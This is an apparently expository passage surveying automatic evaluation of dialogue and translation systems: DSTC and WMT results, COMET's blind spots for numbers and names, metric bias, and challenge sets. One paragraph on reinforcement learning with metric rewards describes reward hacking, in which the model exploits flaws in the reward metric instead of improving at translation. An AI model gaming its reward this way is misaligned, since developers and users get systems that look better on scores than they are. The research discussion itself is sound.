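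The winning entry was *MME-CRS*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022). It combines seven sub-metrics for fluency, relevance, coherence of topic, engagement and specificity. For each quality that people rated, such as appropriateness, the team worked out a separate set of weights:

1. They took 300 rated dialogues from a public collection and computed each sub-metric's Spearman correlation ρ with the ratings. They replaced negative correlations with zero.
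2. They raised the correlations to a power *d* and divided each by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. They averaged the weights over all the public collections that had ratings of that quality.

For sub-metric *k*, the second step is

$$w_k = \frac{\rho_k^{\,d}}{\sum_j \rho_j^{\,d}}$$

Suppose three sub-metrics have correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. With *d* = 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. With *d* = 2, they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so a higher power gives more weight to the best sub-metric. On the hidden data, the team reported an average correlation of 0.310 when it used *d* = 2 for every quality and collection. Choosing *d* separately for each gave 0.296, so the more closely fitted weights did slightly worse.

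Relevance and topic coherence accounted for most of the result. Removing relevance lowered it to 0.295, removing topic coherence lowered it to 0.278, and removing both lowered it to 0.111.

The next table gives the organisers' figures for the public and hidden data. Their figure for MME-CRS on the hidden data, 0.296, is a little lower than the team's.

| Entry | Public data | Hidden data |
| --- | --- | --- |
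| Team 7 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Team 8 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Team 6 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| MME-CRS | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Team 1 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.14 | 0.18 |

All nine teams did worse on the hidden data than on the public data. The organisers expected this because the two datasets differ. But their own baseline did better on the hidden data, so it wasn't harder for every metric. Tuning to the public ratings probably explains much of the teams' drop. Team 7's collapse looks like an extreme case of this, though the organisers don't say what caused it.

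One hidden collection contained only human-written replies. MME-CRS had a correlation of 0.12 on it, which fits the earlier finding that relevance scores are nearly useless when every reply is relevant.

### DSTC11 and DSTC12: prompted judges join in

*Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added Chinese and Spanish, as well as more recent chatbots, including ChatGPT. People rated single replies for appropriateness, richness of content, grammar and relevance. They rated whole conversations for coherence, likeability, informativeness and overall quality. The organisers had to use a selected pool of crowd workers for the English conversations, because agreement between workers was otherwise close to random.

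Team 4 won by combining several classifiers built on XLM-RoBERTa with scores from a prompted GPT-3.5. The table gives average Spearman correlations.

| Entry | Replies, all languages | Conversations, English | Conversations, Chinese | Conversations, Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Team 4 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Team 4's official average for conversations was 0.69, but the Spanish test set had only three conversations. Although Team 4's average falls to 0.62 without Spanish, its lead over the baseline, which averages 0.35, is clearer.

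In a second task, metrics scored English replies that a program had reworded, and their scores were compared with human ratings of the original wording. On single replies, Team 4 again had the highest correlation (0.49, against 0.34 for the baseline). On whole conversations, no team beat the baseline's 0.48, and Team 4 scored 0.30. This is weak evidence that rewording makes the metrics less accurate. There were only 59 conversations, so if the measured correlation for one quality was 0.30, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5. Some of the rewording may also have made the replies worse, and the organisers wanted better paraphrases.

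Another team used prompted language models to score single replies. Its model gave every reply the same score for grammar, so the team submitted random numbers for grammar instead, and still came second.

The twelfth DSTC, in 2025, switched to evaluating only whole conversations. Students talked with one of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for about 15 turns on an assigned topic, such as finding an apartment. They then rated ten qualities, including empathy, trust, curiosity and whether the chatbot seemed skilled, talented and capable. The test set had 120 conversations. Entries could only use open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the best automatic judges of the time could do.

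The organisers' own baseline, a plain prompt to Llama 3 8B, came first with an average correlation of 0.168. Even that figure is generous because it averages absolute values, so ranking conversations the wrong way round also raised a metric's score. According to the *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, the organisers used absolute values in case a team had scored some quality in reverse. The middle column below keeps the signs.

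| Entry | Official average | Average with signs | Overall quality only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, Llama 3 8B | 0.168 | 0.122 | 0.38 |
| Team 1 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.31 |
| Team 2 | 0.136 | 0.090 | 0.31 |

If the signs of the correlations are kept, Team 2 ranks ahead of Team 1. All three entries had a negative correlation for skill. The baseline was prompted to rate competence, so it can't have scored skill in reverse. Every metric scored Mistral's chatbot relatively high, while the students placed it much lower. The organisers suspect that this explains most of the drop in performance from the development data to the test data.

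### Stronger judges, 2025 and 2026

Larger models do better, at least on older test sets. *DRE* (2025) reports correlations above 0.6 for most prompted judges on three established collections. But Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) argue in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* that such collections rely on replies from outdated chatbots and on qualities like fluency, which newer chatbots rarely lack. They had people annotate more recent machine-written dialogues and found that GPT-4 struggled to detect the faults in them.

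Results on new material vary widely. *MultiTalk* (2026), which tests speech models in conversations with several people, reports Spearman correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 between people and a judge based on Gemma 4 31B. The 100 samples came from five models, and large differences between them may explain some of this agreement. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) also reports very high correlations. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), where programming agents converse with a simulated user, agreement on 360 dialogues was substantial for naturalness (a weighted kappa of 0.70) and moderate for coherence (0.51).

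Other studies found much less agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest judge in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), but its correlations with human judgments were 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. *StoryMI* (2026) tested judges on machine-written therapy conversations. The correlation was 0.33 for how deeply a conversation explored an issue and 0.36 for whether it made progress, but near zero for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method. The human raters agreed well on adherence (a kappa of 0.79), so noise in their ratings can't explain that result.

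A judge validated on one kind of conversation may not work on another. More than one study has found that judges are weak on empathy. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) found that reasoning models judged dialogue better than other models but clearly worse than people, especially on empathy and common sense.

### A human evaluation that gave the same ranking twice

Low correlations with human ratings would be weak evidence against dialogue metrics if the ratings were too noisy to repeat. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. Crowd workers chatted with a system on a topic of their choice, writing at least ten messages. They then used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with seven statements, such as that the conversation was fun or that the chatbot kept repeating itself. The researchers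 standardised each worker's scores.

Each worker talked to six chatbots in random order. One was a deliberately bad system that gave random replies with some of the words swapped for unrelated ones. The researchers discarded workers who did not rate this system significantly below the other five. This check doesn't require workers to agree with each other, and a worker who rates everything highly fails it. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed.

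The study compared ten systems, which were five designs, each with and without a persona (a few invented facts about the speaker). The researchers then repeated the whole experiment. The systems' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969, even though workers chose their own topics. When the researchers set the topic in a third run, the correlation with the first was 0.984. The systems differed a lot in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, but significance tests on pairs of systems also led to the same conclusion in both of the first two runs in 82% of cases.

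Word-overlap metrics tended to rank these systems in the opposite order to people. Their correlations with the overall human scores were −0.88 for BLEU-4, −0.80 for ROUGE-L and −0.32 for METEOR. The researchers computed the metric scores on recorded conversations because live ones have no reference replies. The rankings were reversed probably in part because the designs people preferred select an existing human reply, which can be good without resembling the reference. The designs people ranked lowest write their own replies and tend to use common phrases, which match the reference more often.

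FED and USR need no references, so Ji and colleagues ran them on the live conversations. The table shows how well each metric correlates with human ratings, alongside the agreement between the two human runs. The FED column is for the version with the medium-sized language model.

| Quality | Human runs 1 and 2 | FED | USR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 0.97 | 0.59 | −0.23 |
| Not repetitive | 0.94 | 0.84 | −0.71 |
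| Not robotic | 0.65 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Consistent | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| On topic | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Interesting | 0.95 | 0.03 | −0.45 |
| Fluent | 0.96 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Fun | 0.93 | −0.34 | −0.38 |

FED was good at detecting repetition, but its correlations for most other qualities were weak or negative. With only ten systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so even FED's overall correlation of 0.59 could be due to chance. With a larger language model, FED's correlation for fun was 0.12 instead of −0.34, which also suggests that the smaller correlations are mostly noise.

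### Recorded replies and live conversations

Most of the datasets Yeh and colleagues used are static. Researchers take a recorded conversation between people, have a chatbot write the next reply, and ask people to rate that reply. The chatbot never has to build on its own mistakes, and nobody responds to what it wrote. In an interactive evaluation, a person talks with the chatbot, so each turn depends on the ones before, and the person can ask what the chatbot meant.

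Who gives the rating may also matter. Two of the public collections in DSTC10 consist of whole conversations. In one, outside annotators rated the conversations, and MME-CRS had a correlation of 0.47 with their ratings. In the other, people rated conversations they had just had, and the correlation was 0.09. Part of the gap could have other causes, because the chatbots differed and the second collection has only one person's opinion of each conversation. But correlations were also low in DSTC12, which used participants' ratings too.

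Mehri and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment that compared users' ratings of a smart-home assistant with observers' ratings. The observers rated the users' dialogues and also simulated ones. Models trained only on observers' ratings of simulated dialogues predicted the users' ratings fairly well for intelligence, naturalness and overall quality. The researchers did not find this for every quality they asked about, which also included friendliness and enjoyment.

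### Why dialogue has no equivalent of WMT's yearly ratings

Researchers working on translation metrics get fresh ratings of current systems every year, largely because WMT needs them for its translation contest. Dialogue has no contest that runs every year with the same purpose. DSTC's organisers choose new problems for each edition, so only some years have had an evaluation track, and the track's organisers have had to collect conversations and ratings themselves. DSTC held its twelfth workshop in August 2025 and had not announced the programme of a thirteenth by June 2026.

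Dialogue ratings also go out of date faster than translation ratings. A new translation system can be tested on existing source texts, but testing a new chatbot interactively means finding people to hold new conversations with it.

MEDAL offers a cheaper way to get new dialogues for testing metrics. Mendonça and colleagues had language models play the user in six languages, giving each one a scene, a personality and a mood, and generated 38,400 conversations with eight chatbots. Professional annotators then rated 600 of them, scoring the simulated users 4 or 5 out of 5 for human-likeness in 98% of these dialogues. But the researchers used GPT-4.1's labels to select a balanced sample of faults, so the 600 may contain too few of the faults that GPT-4.1 overlooks. Simulated users also can't show whether real users would have enjoyed the conversations.

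Results from different years are harder to combine without common definitions. Mehri and colleagues point out that researchers have used "fluency", "readability" and "grammaticality" for the same quality, and have invented a new scheme for most large annotation projects. Their report came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation funded in July 2021. The participants asked researchers to publish their full instructions to annotators and to agree on standard ones. They also wanted a permanent benchmark for metrics, with a working group that would meet regularly and add new data as chatbots improved.

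They also asked for metrics that score separate qualities, give reasons and resist manipulation. They doubted that correlation with ratings was a sufficient test, and suggested comparing rankings or measuring what a conversation achieves, such as how much students learn from a tutoring system. They described metrics as a supplement to human evaluation, not a replacement for it.

DSTC11 and DSTC12 followed some of this advice by including more languages and scoring each quality separately. But their organisers still used different lists of qualities. People rated whole conversations on four qualities in 2023 and ten in 2025, and only the overall rating was on both lists.

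## How learned metrics fail

COMET-22 was among the best metrics at WMT in 2022, but in 2025 it ranked translation systems less accurately than chrF. In DSTC10, every team's dialogue metric did worse on hidden data than on public data. Drops like these have at least three causes. Developers may have tuned the systems under test to score well on the metric. The text may be unlike the metric's training data. Or the metric may give too little weight to one kind of error, such as a wrong number, even when the text resembles that data.

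### Systems tuned to a metric

A translation model can produce many translations of the same sentence. The simplest way to get a single one is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. One alternative is reranking, in which a program samples a hundred or so candidates, scores each with a reference-free metric, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes the choice with a metric that needs a reference. Since no reference exists for a new sentence, the other candidates stand in for it, and the program keeps the candidate that agrees best with all of them on average:

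$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in C}\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h' \in S} u(x, h, h')$$

Here *x* is the source, *C* the set of candidates, *S* the set of stand-in references (usually the same samples) and *u* the metric, called the utility in this role. Suppose the candidates for "Non parliamo italiano" are "We don't speak Italian", "We do not speak Italian" and "I don't speak Spanish". If the metric gives the first two a similarity of 0.95, the first and third 0.60, and the second and third 0.50, then the candidates' average similarities to the other two are 0.775, 0.725 and 0.55, so the program picks the first. This works well when most samples have the right meaning and the errors in the rest differ from one another.

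Developers can also use a metric as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes translations, the metric scores them, and training makes high-scoring translations more probable. *RIVAL* (2025) traces this practice to work from 2016 and 2018 that used BLEU as the reward. Newer methods use learned metrics, and one of them converts the errors xCOMET marks into a separate reward for each token. The risk is reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward instead of getting better at the task. *Mending the Holes* (2026) deals with this problem in multilingual translation.

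Even a metric without systematic bias will overrate translations chosen for their high scores. Suppose 128 candidates are equally good, and the metric's errors on them are independent and normally distributed. The top score will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, although the chosen translation is no better than the rest. Real metrics also have systematic faults, and a search over many candidates tends to pick translations that these faults overrate. Reinforcement learning can exploit the faults even more, since it can lead the model to write translations it would hardly ever have sampled before.

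### Wrong numbers and names under COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this effect to look for faults in COMET. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence in WMT's 2021 German–English and English–German test sets, and used MBR decoding with different metrics to choose among them. In one German sentence, a musician left a band in 1970. The translation chosen with COMET gave the year as 1980, although most of the samples had the right year.

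They then compared the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source, and the names of people with those in a human reference. The table gives the F1 of the matches. Beam search does not use a metric. The 2020 version of COMET was trained on direct assessment, and the 2021 version on MQM.

| Translation chosen by | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
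| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| COMET, 2020, retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Some mismatched numbers are correct translations, such as "3 pm" rendered as "15:00", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatches by hand. About 3% of all numbers were false alarms, whichever metric was used to select the translations. Real errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version, so training on expert MQM annotations evidently did not fix the problem.

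They also changed one thing at a time in a correct translation and measured how far the 2020 version's score fell. For German–English, the average drop was 0.320 when a noun was replaced with another noun, 0.122 when a name was replaced, and only 0.064 when a number was replaced. Many of the samples used as references contain errors, but these don't fully explain the difference. With two human translations as the references, a wrong noun still lowered the score more than four times as much as a wrong number.

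In an earlier WMT test, COMET usually scored a correct translation above a copy with altered numbers. The two results are compatible because COMET lowers the score for a wrong number, but by so little that slightly smoother wording elsewhere in the sentence can offset the penalty.

To make the metric more sensitive to such errors, Amrhein and Sennrich retrained it on 640,000 real translations plus about 61,000 with damaged numbers or names, whose ratings they lowered by up to 0.8 standard deviations. With the largest penalty (last row of the table), the retrained metric let fewer errors through, but it still did worse than the better of BLEU and chrF++ in every column. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers so similarly that fine-tuning can't easily separate them.

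Retraining changed COMET's average correlation with human rankings of systems by no more than 0.006, so a standard comparison with those rankings would not have revealed the fault or shown that retraining had fixed it.

### Related metrics share the bias

Developers who choose translations with one metric often report the scores of another, assuming that this makes the test fair. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this assumption in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations of each segment in 14 language pairs from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, then picked the best translation according to each metric in turn. In this table, lower scores are better for MetricX and higher scores are better for the other metrics.

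| Translation chosen by | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 51.7 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 58.6 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the translations selected using it. More worryingly, selecting with any of the three trained metrics also raised the scores from the other two, so a developer who selected with MetricX and tested with xCOMET would have reported a clear gain.

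Human raters marked MQM errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. In their ratings, choosing translations by a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, and it was significantly worse in four cases, including MetricX for Chinese–English. The chosen translations were less accurate than the greedy ones for most language pairs, but they were generally more fluent in the two pairs with the most training data, English–German and Chinese–English.

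A Chinese customer asked a seller whether an order had shipped, and the seller replied that it had not but would go out that afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET both selected a fluent English translation that wrongly said the seller did not have the item in stock yet. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, MetricX compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source, so a made-up detail that recurs in many samples raises the score of a candidate that contains it.

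The best remedy in this study was to combine several metrics. A program ranks the 128 candidates separately by each metric and keeps the one with the best average rank. CometKiwi and COMET-22 both scored the out-of-stock version below the greedy one, so the full ensemble did not select it. The best ensemble was significantly better than greedy decoding in the human evaluation, and ranked first in every language pair except English–Hindi. The metrics apparently have different faults, which partly cancel out.

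Comparing all pairs of 128 candidates takes 16,384 comparisons per segment for each metric. Cutting the candidates to 32 with reference-free metrics first reduces this to 1,024.

Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from better fluency, which older translation models lacked and Gemini already had. That seems plausible, but the study covers only one translation model, and only one person rated each translation. It also does not resolve how to test such systems automatically, since an ensemble used to select translations would be biased in evaluating them.

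### What happened at WMT25 without the tuned systems

Some systems in WMT's translation contest use reranking or MBR decoding, and the organisers warned in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that an automatic ranking might favour them. In the metrics contest, the organisers measured the effect on the metrics by recomputing each metric's SPA without the systems that developers might have tuned, which left mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

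| Metric | All systems | Selected systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| TASER, with references | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, with references | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.526 | 0.551 |
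| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 |

COMET-22 and MetricX-25 did better on the smaller test, while results for the fixed rules and the best prompted judges barely changed. Several weak prompted judges, such as Command R7B, did worse, so the test wasn't easier for every metric.

The translation-only sentinel, which scores only how good the text looks, gained more than any other metric. This suggests that the removed systems' output looked better as text than people judged it to be as translation, much like the out-of-stock example.

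The organisers did not know for certain which systems had used metrics, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as size, since small research systems are less likely than commercial models to be in the selected group. CometKiwi's small gain is also a little odd, because developers often use it for reranking. Even so, the pattern across metrics is what tuning would produce, though tuning could explain only about half of COMET-22's deficit against GPT-4.1, which was still 0.070 ahead on the selected systems.

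The organisers advised developers not to evaluate versions of a system with any metric used in its training. The human ratings of Gemini's translations support a stricter rule that would also exclude related metrics.

Prompted judges may have been less affected because few developers had optimised against them by 2025. That advantage may not last, because any score that guides development for long enough can become a target, even if no one uses it as a reward. Tencent's *Hy-MT3*, for example, uses a prompted judge as its main measure of progress throughout.

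### New subjects and languages

A supervised metric learns how features of a translation relate to human ratings. The rated texts from WMT are mostly news and other general text, and the relationship may differ for other kinds of text. In 2024, Vilém Zouhar and other researchers tested this on biomedical translations in 11 language pairs, with new MQM ratings. Metrics fine-tuned on human ratings lost much more of their accuracy on these texts than word-matching rules did, and also more than learned metrics that were not trained on ratings. A supervised metric's lead on WMT data may therefore shrink or disappear on medical text.

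A change in the kind of text doesn't always matter, though. Kovacs and colleagues suspected that MBR decoding had performed worse than they hoped because WMT's 2023 texts included speech transcripts and social media posts, which were rare in the metrics' training data. But they found no clear difference in results between these and other kinds of text.

Learned metrics are less reliable for languages with little text. SSA-MTE, a WMT25 challenge set, contains almost 12,800 human ratings of translations by six systems. Its 11 language pairs combine sub-Saharan African languages with English, French or Portuguese. Most metrics had a Spearman correlation below 0.4 with the ratings, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa it was only about 0.1. chrF, which requires no training, did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest supervised entry.

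*Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) suggests the opposite. COMET and MetricX had no Esperanto in their fine-tuning data, so the researchers treated their scores with caution and chose chrF++ as their main metric, based on WMT25's results. They then had one annotator per translation direction rank three translations of each of 100 sentences. The table shows how often each metric scored the better of two translations higher, where guessing would give 50%.

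| Metric | Spanish–Esperanto | Esperanto–Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 52% | 67% |
| chrF++ | 56% | 67% |
| COMET | 60% | 71% |
| MetricX | 66% | 71% |

The learned metrics did best in both directions. Each direction had only about 290 comparisons, so leads of three or four points could be due to chance. MetricX's lead of about ten points over chrF++ for translations into Esperanto is more convincing.

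The language models underlying both metrics were pre-trained on Esperanto text, and the language is well represented online. About 80% of its vocabulary comes from Romance languages, which these models handle well. Emakhuwa has neither advantage to the same degree. The two results suggest that a metric can work without ratings in a language more easily than without ordinary text in it. De Gibert and de Gibert suspect that the Romance vocabulary helped, and want tests on a broader set of languages.

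### Scores that differ between languages

Developers of multilingual systems often average a metric's scores over many languages. This assumes that a given score means the same quality in every language, but the WMT25 organisers warn that trained metrics tend to give lower scores to translations into less common languages.

Averaging a metric's scores across languages can favor the system that makes more errors. Suppose each error lowers the score by 0.02 in German and by 0.08 in Hindi. System A makes three errors per segment in German and one in Hindi, while system B makes one in German and two in Hindi. A loses 0.06 in German and 0.08 in Hindi, an average of 0.07. B loses 0.02 in German and 0.16 in Hindi, an average of 0.09. A therefore gets the higher average score, even though B makes fewer errors overall.

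Testing for this bias requires translations of equal quality in different languages, which ordinary ratings can't guarantee. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *XQ-MEval*, created them artificially for nine translation directions. They started from good translations, used a program to insert errors of the types that MQM defines, and asked native speakers to remove unsuitable ones. They then combined errors to produce translations of a chosen quality. Because they controlled the number and type of errors, they could compare scores across languages directly.

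Nine widely used metrics gave different scores to equally good translations in different languages, and the average scores across languages did not agree consistently with human judgment. The proposed remedy is to align the score distributions across languages before averaging. In the example above, dividing each loss by the usual loss per error would put B ahead. This corrects the scale, but it doesn't help a metric that can't tell good translations from bad ones in some language.

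Part of the bias may come from the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces before the model processes it. Machine Translate lists a WMT26 paper in which Salvin and Hingmire diagnose and correct a script bias in COMET for Indian languages, which they attribute to the tokeniser. It also lists a paper titled "Translation Metrics Cannot Judge What Their Tokeniser Deletes". If a tokeniser drops a character, a right and a wrong spelling can become identical input, which the model cannot learn to distinguish however many ratings it is trained on.

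### Long documents

Most metrics were trained on single sentences or short paragraphs, and some can't process much longer text. Kovacs and colleagues give limits of 512 tokens for the COMET family and 1,024 for MetricX. Developers who want to score a document usually split it into parts, score each part and average the results, which misses inconsistencies between the parts.

Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, tested whether metrics work better when they score longer passages. They took translations from English into French, Spanish and German, averaging 11 sentences each, and made small changes that leave most sentences acceptable on their own but make the whole text worse. In one test, a synonym replaces a word that should recur. In another, the past tense switches back and forth. They scored overlapping windows of one to nine sentences, averaged the results, and counted how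 often the original scored higher than the altered version.

| Metric | Synonyms, 1 sentence | Synonyms, 9 sentences | Tense, 1 sentence | Tense, 9 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore | 79% | 79% | 66% | 68% |
| COMET-22 | 64% | 56% | about 50% | about 50% |
| CometKiwi | 38% | 58% | 32% | 52% |

BERTScore's good results don't show that it measures consistency. In the synonym test, the original word occurred in the reference in 56% of cases and the replacement in under 5%, so BERTScore could pick the original by its closeness to the reference alone. This also explains why BERTScore did just as well on isolated sentences, where no inconsistency is visible. CometKiwi, which uses no reference, improved with context, but only from below chance to slightly above it.

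Longer windows also had drawbacks. When the researchers split a sentence in two at a comma without making it worse, COMET-22 scored the split version lower in 76% of cases with one-sentence windows and in 89% with nine-sentence windows.

Dahan and colleagues recommend windows of about three sentences as a compromise. They also conclude that no metric they tested really measures the coherence of a document. Their only prompted judge was GEMBA-MQM with the small model GPT-4o mini, so stronger judges may do better.

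### Errors that metrics overlook

Challenge sets can reveal faults that are too rare in ordinary test data to affect a metric's correlation with human ratings. CoDrift, from WMT25, contains 3,326 translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent text with no basis in the source. The invented parts vary in length and in how close they stay to the topic. CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave these translations high scores.

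Omissions are the opposite fault. When Dahan and colleagues removed about a fifth of a document's sentences, nearly all metrics detected the omissions when scoring sentence by sentence. But that test is easy, because it compares sentences with source sentences they don't translate. With nine-sentence windows, accuracy dropped for every metric, to 75% for GEMBA-MQM. The remaining good sentences dilute the effect of the missing ones, as the earlier calculation with averaged vectors would predict. Maksim Silchenko's QEbreak audit, also at WMT26, examined whether metrics treat omissions and additions differently.

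Learned metrics can also show gender bias, scoring two acceptable translations differently when they differ only in gender. "The engineer called" can become "El ingeniero llamó" or "La ingeniera llamó" in Spanish, and both are correct without further context. The WMT25 challenge set GAMBIT+ has such pairs for every occupation in an international list, in 33 combinations of three source and 11 target languages.

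All ten metrics analysed gave significantly different scores to the masculine and feminine versions of a translation. The test was large enough for even trivial differences to be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more. The average normalised gap was over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for a COMET variant called rankedCOMET, but under 4% for the Polycand and Polyic metrics. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but many scored the feminine version higher for jobs such as nursing, midwifery and cleaning.

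UvA-MT's gap is probably large because it uses likelihood as a score. If "ingeniero" is more common than "ingeniera" in the model's training text, the masculine sentence is more probable, whatever its quality. Reranking translations with such a metric would make a system choose the stereotyped form more often.

A reference-free metric can also lack the information to judge a translation. English "we" may or may not include the listener, but Tamil has a separate word for each meaning, and the source alone doesn't show which one is correct. The title of a WMT26 paper in Machine Translate's programme states the general result: "Under Reference-Free Evaluation, Dropping a Distinction the Source Never Made Is Free".

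Several metrics also gave unexpected scores to empty translations, text in the wrong language and mixed-language text in MSLC25, a small WMT25 challenge set. The set's developers urge others to test metrics on such cases before releasing them.

A separate check may work better than retraining for errors that a fixed rule can detect. The program that Amrhein and Sennrich used to compare numbers raised a false alarm on only about 3% of the numbers, and it needs no ratings. It could flag a changed year for a person to review, much as the language identifier caught Russian text among the Kazakh references for WMT26. Drift and omission are harder to detect this way because a free translation may legitimately merge, reorder or rephrase sentences.

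## Why benchmarks still need human judgments

A benchmark is a shared test on which developers compare systems, such as WMT's yearly translation test. Once the systems have produced their output, a metric can score all of it at a small fraction of the cost of human ratings. The organisers of WMT25 nevertheless wrote in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that human evaluation "remains indispensable". The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

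1. Only agreement with human judgments shows whether a metric measures quality.
2. That agreement changes with the language, the kind of text and the systems under test.
3. Developers tune their systems to the metrics they know, which changes the agreement again.
4. Agreement on an old benchmark therefore doesn't show how well a metric works on a new one, so the new one needs human judgments of its own.

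### Checking a metric without people

Quality here means quality to a reader, so the first premise may look true by definition. Researchers have still looked for cheaper evidence.

Agreement between metrics is weak evidence that any of them is right, because metrics trained on similar data can share the same faults. The three metrics that Kanojia and colleagues used to choose references for WMT26 had pairwise correlations of 0.79 to 0.87, mainly because each could separate usable translations from broken ones. All three missed the Russian translations among the Kazakh ones. Among the 1,409 WMT25 translations that people had rated best, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi.

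Deliberately damaged text is a better substitute, because its quality is known in advance. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases, so they graded each metric by the correlation between its scores and the damage levels. They then graded the same metrics against existing human ratings and computed the Spearman correlation between the two sets of grades. A high correlation means that the synthetic test ranks metrics much as human ratings do. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across three language models with two prompts each.

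| Data | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering, Czech | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Translation, Czech–Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Translation, English–Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Translation, English–Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |

The synthetic test worked well for question answering. Its high values for Czech–Ukrainian are partly an accident, because the usual ROUGE software discards Cyrillic letters and almost any test would therefore rank ROUGE last. On the other two language pairs, the synthetic test often ranked metrics in the wrong order. Eigler and colleagues suggest that English–Czech is difficult because the competing systems are all good, which is increasingly common. They tested variants of seven older metrics, from BLEU to COMET, and no prompted judges, so the results provide little evidence about the metrics that now lead.

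The researchers could tell where their method worked only because these tasks already had human ratings. They accept that a new task or language may need a small set of ratings to check the method. Synthetic data can therefore reduce the number of human ratings needed to validate a metric, for some tasks by a lot, but it cannot replace them entirely.

### The same metric on a different test

Lavie and colleagues, in their report on the WMT25 metrics task, call robustness across languages a major challenge. That year's translation task shows how an automatic judge can mislead in one language and not in another. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, had GPT-4.1 and Command A score the human references for 13 language pairs. The references for Russian and Icelandic got the lowest averages, 69.7 and 72.9 out of 100. Human raters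 also had doubts about the Russian reference, which ended up in the third group of translations. But they ranked the Icelandic reference alone in first place, 20 points ahead of the best machine translation. Averages from different languages aren't strictly comparable, but an organiser using these scores to find poor references would have suspected both.

Most of the Icelandic error probably came from Command A, which scored that reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Command A's developers had not optimised it for Icelandic.

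More recent data show how much a metric's agreement with people depends on its generation. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took about 200 paragraphs per language pair from WMT25, sampled eight translations of each, and tested whether metrics ranked the eight as people did. The prompted judges compared two translations at a time, in both orders. The last column shows how often a judge changed its verdict when the order was reversed.

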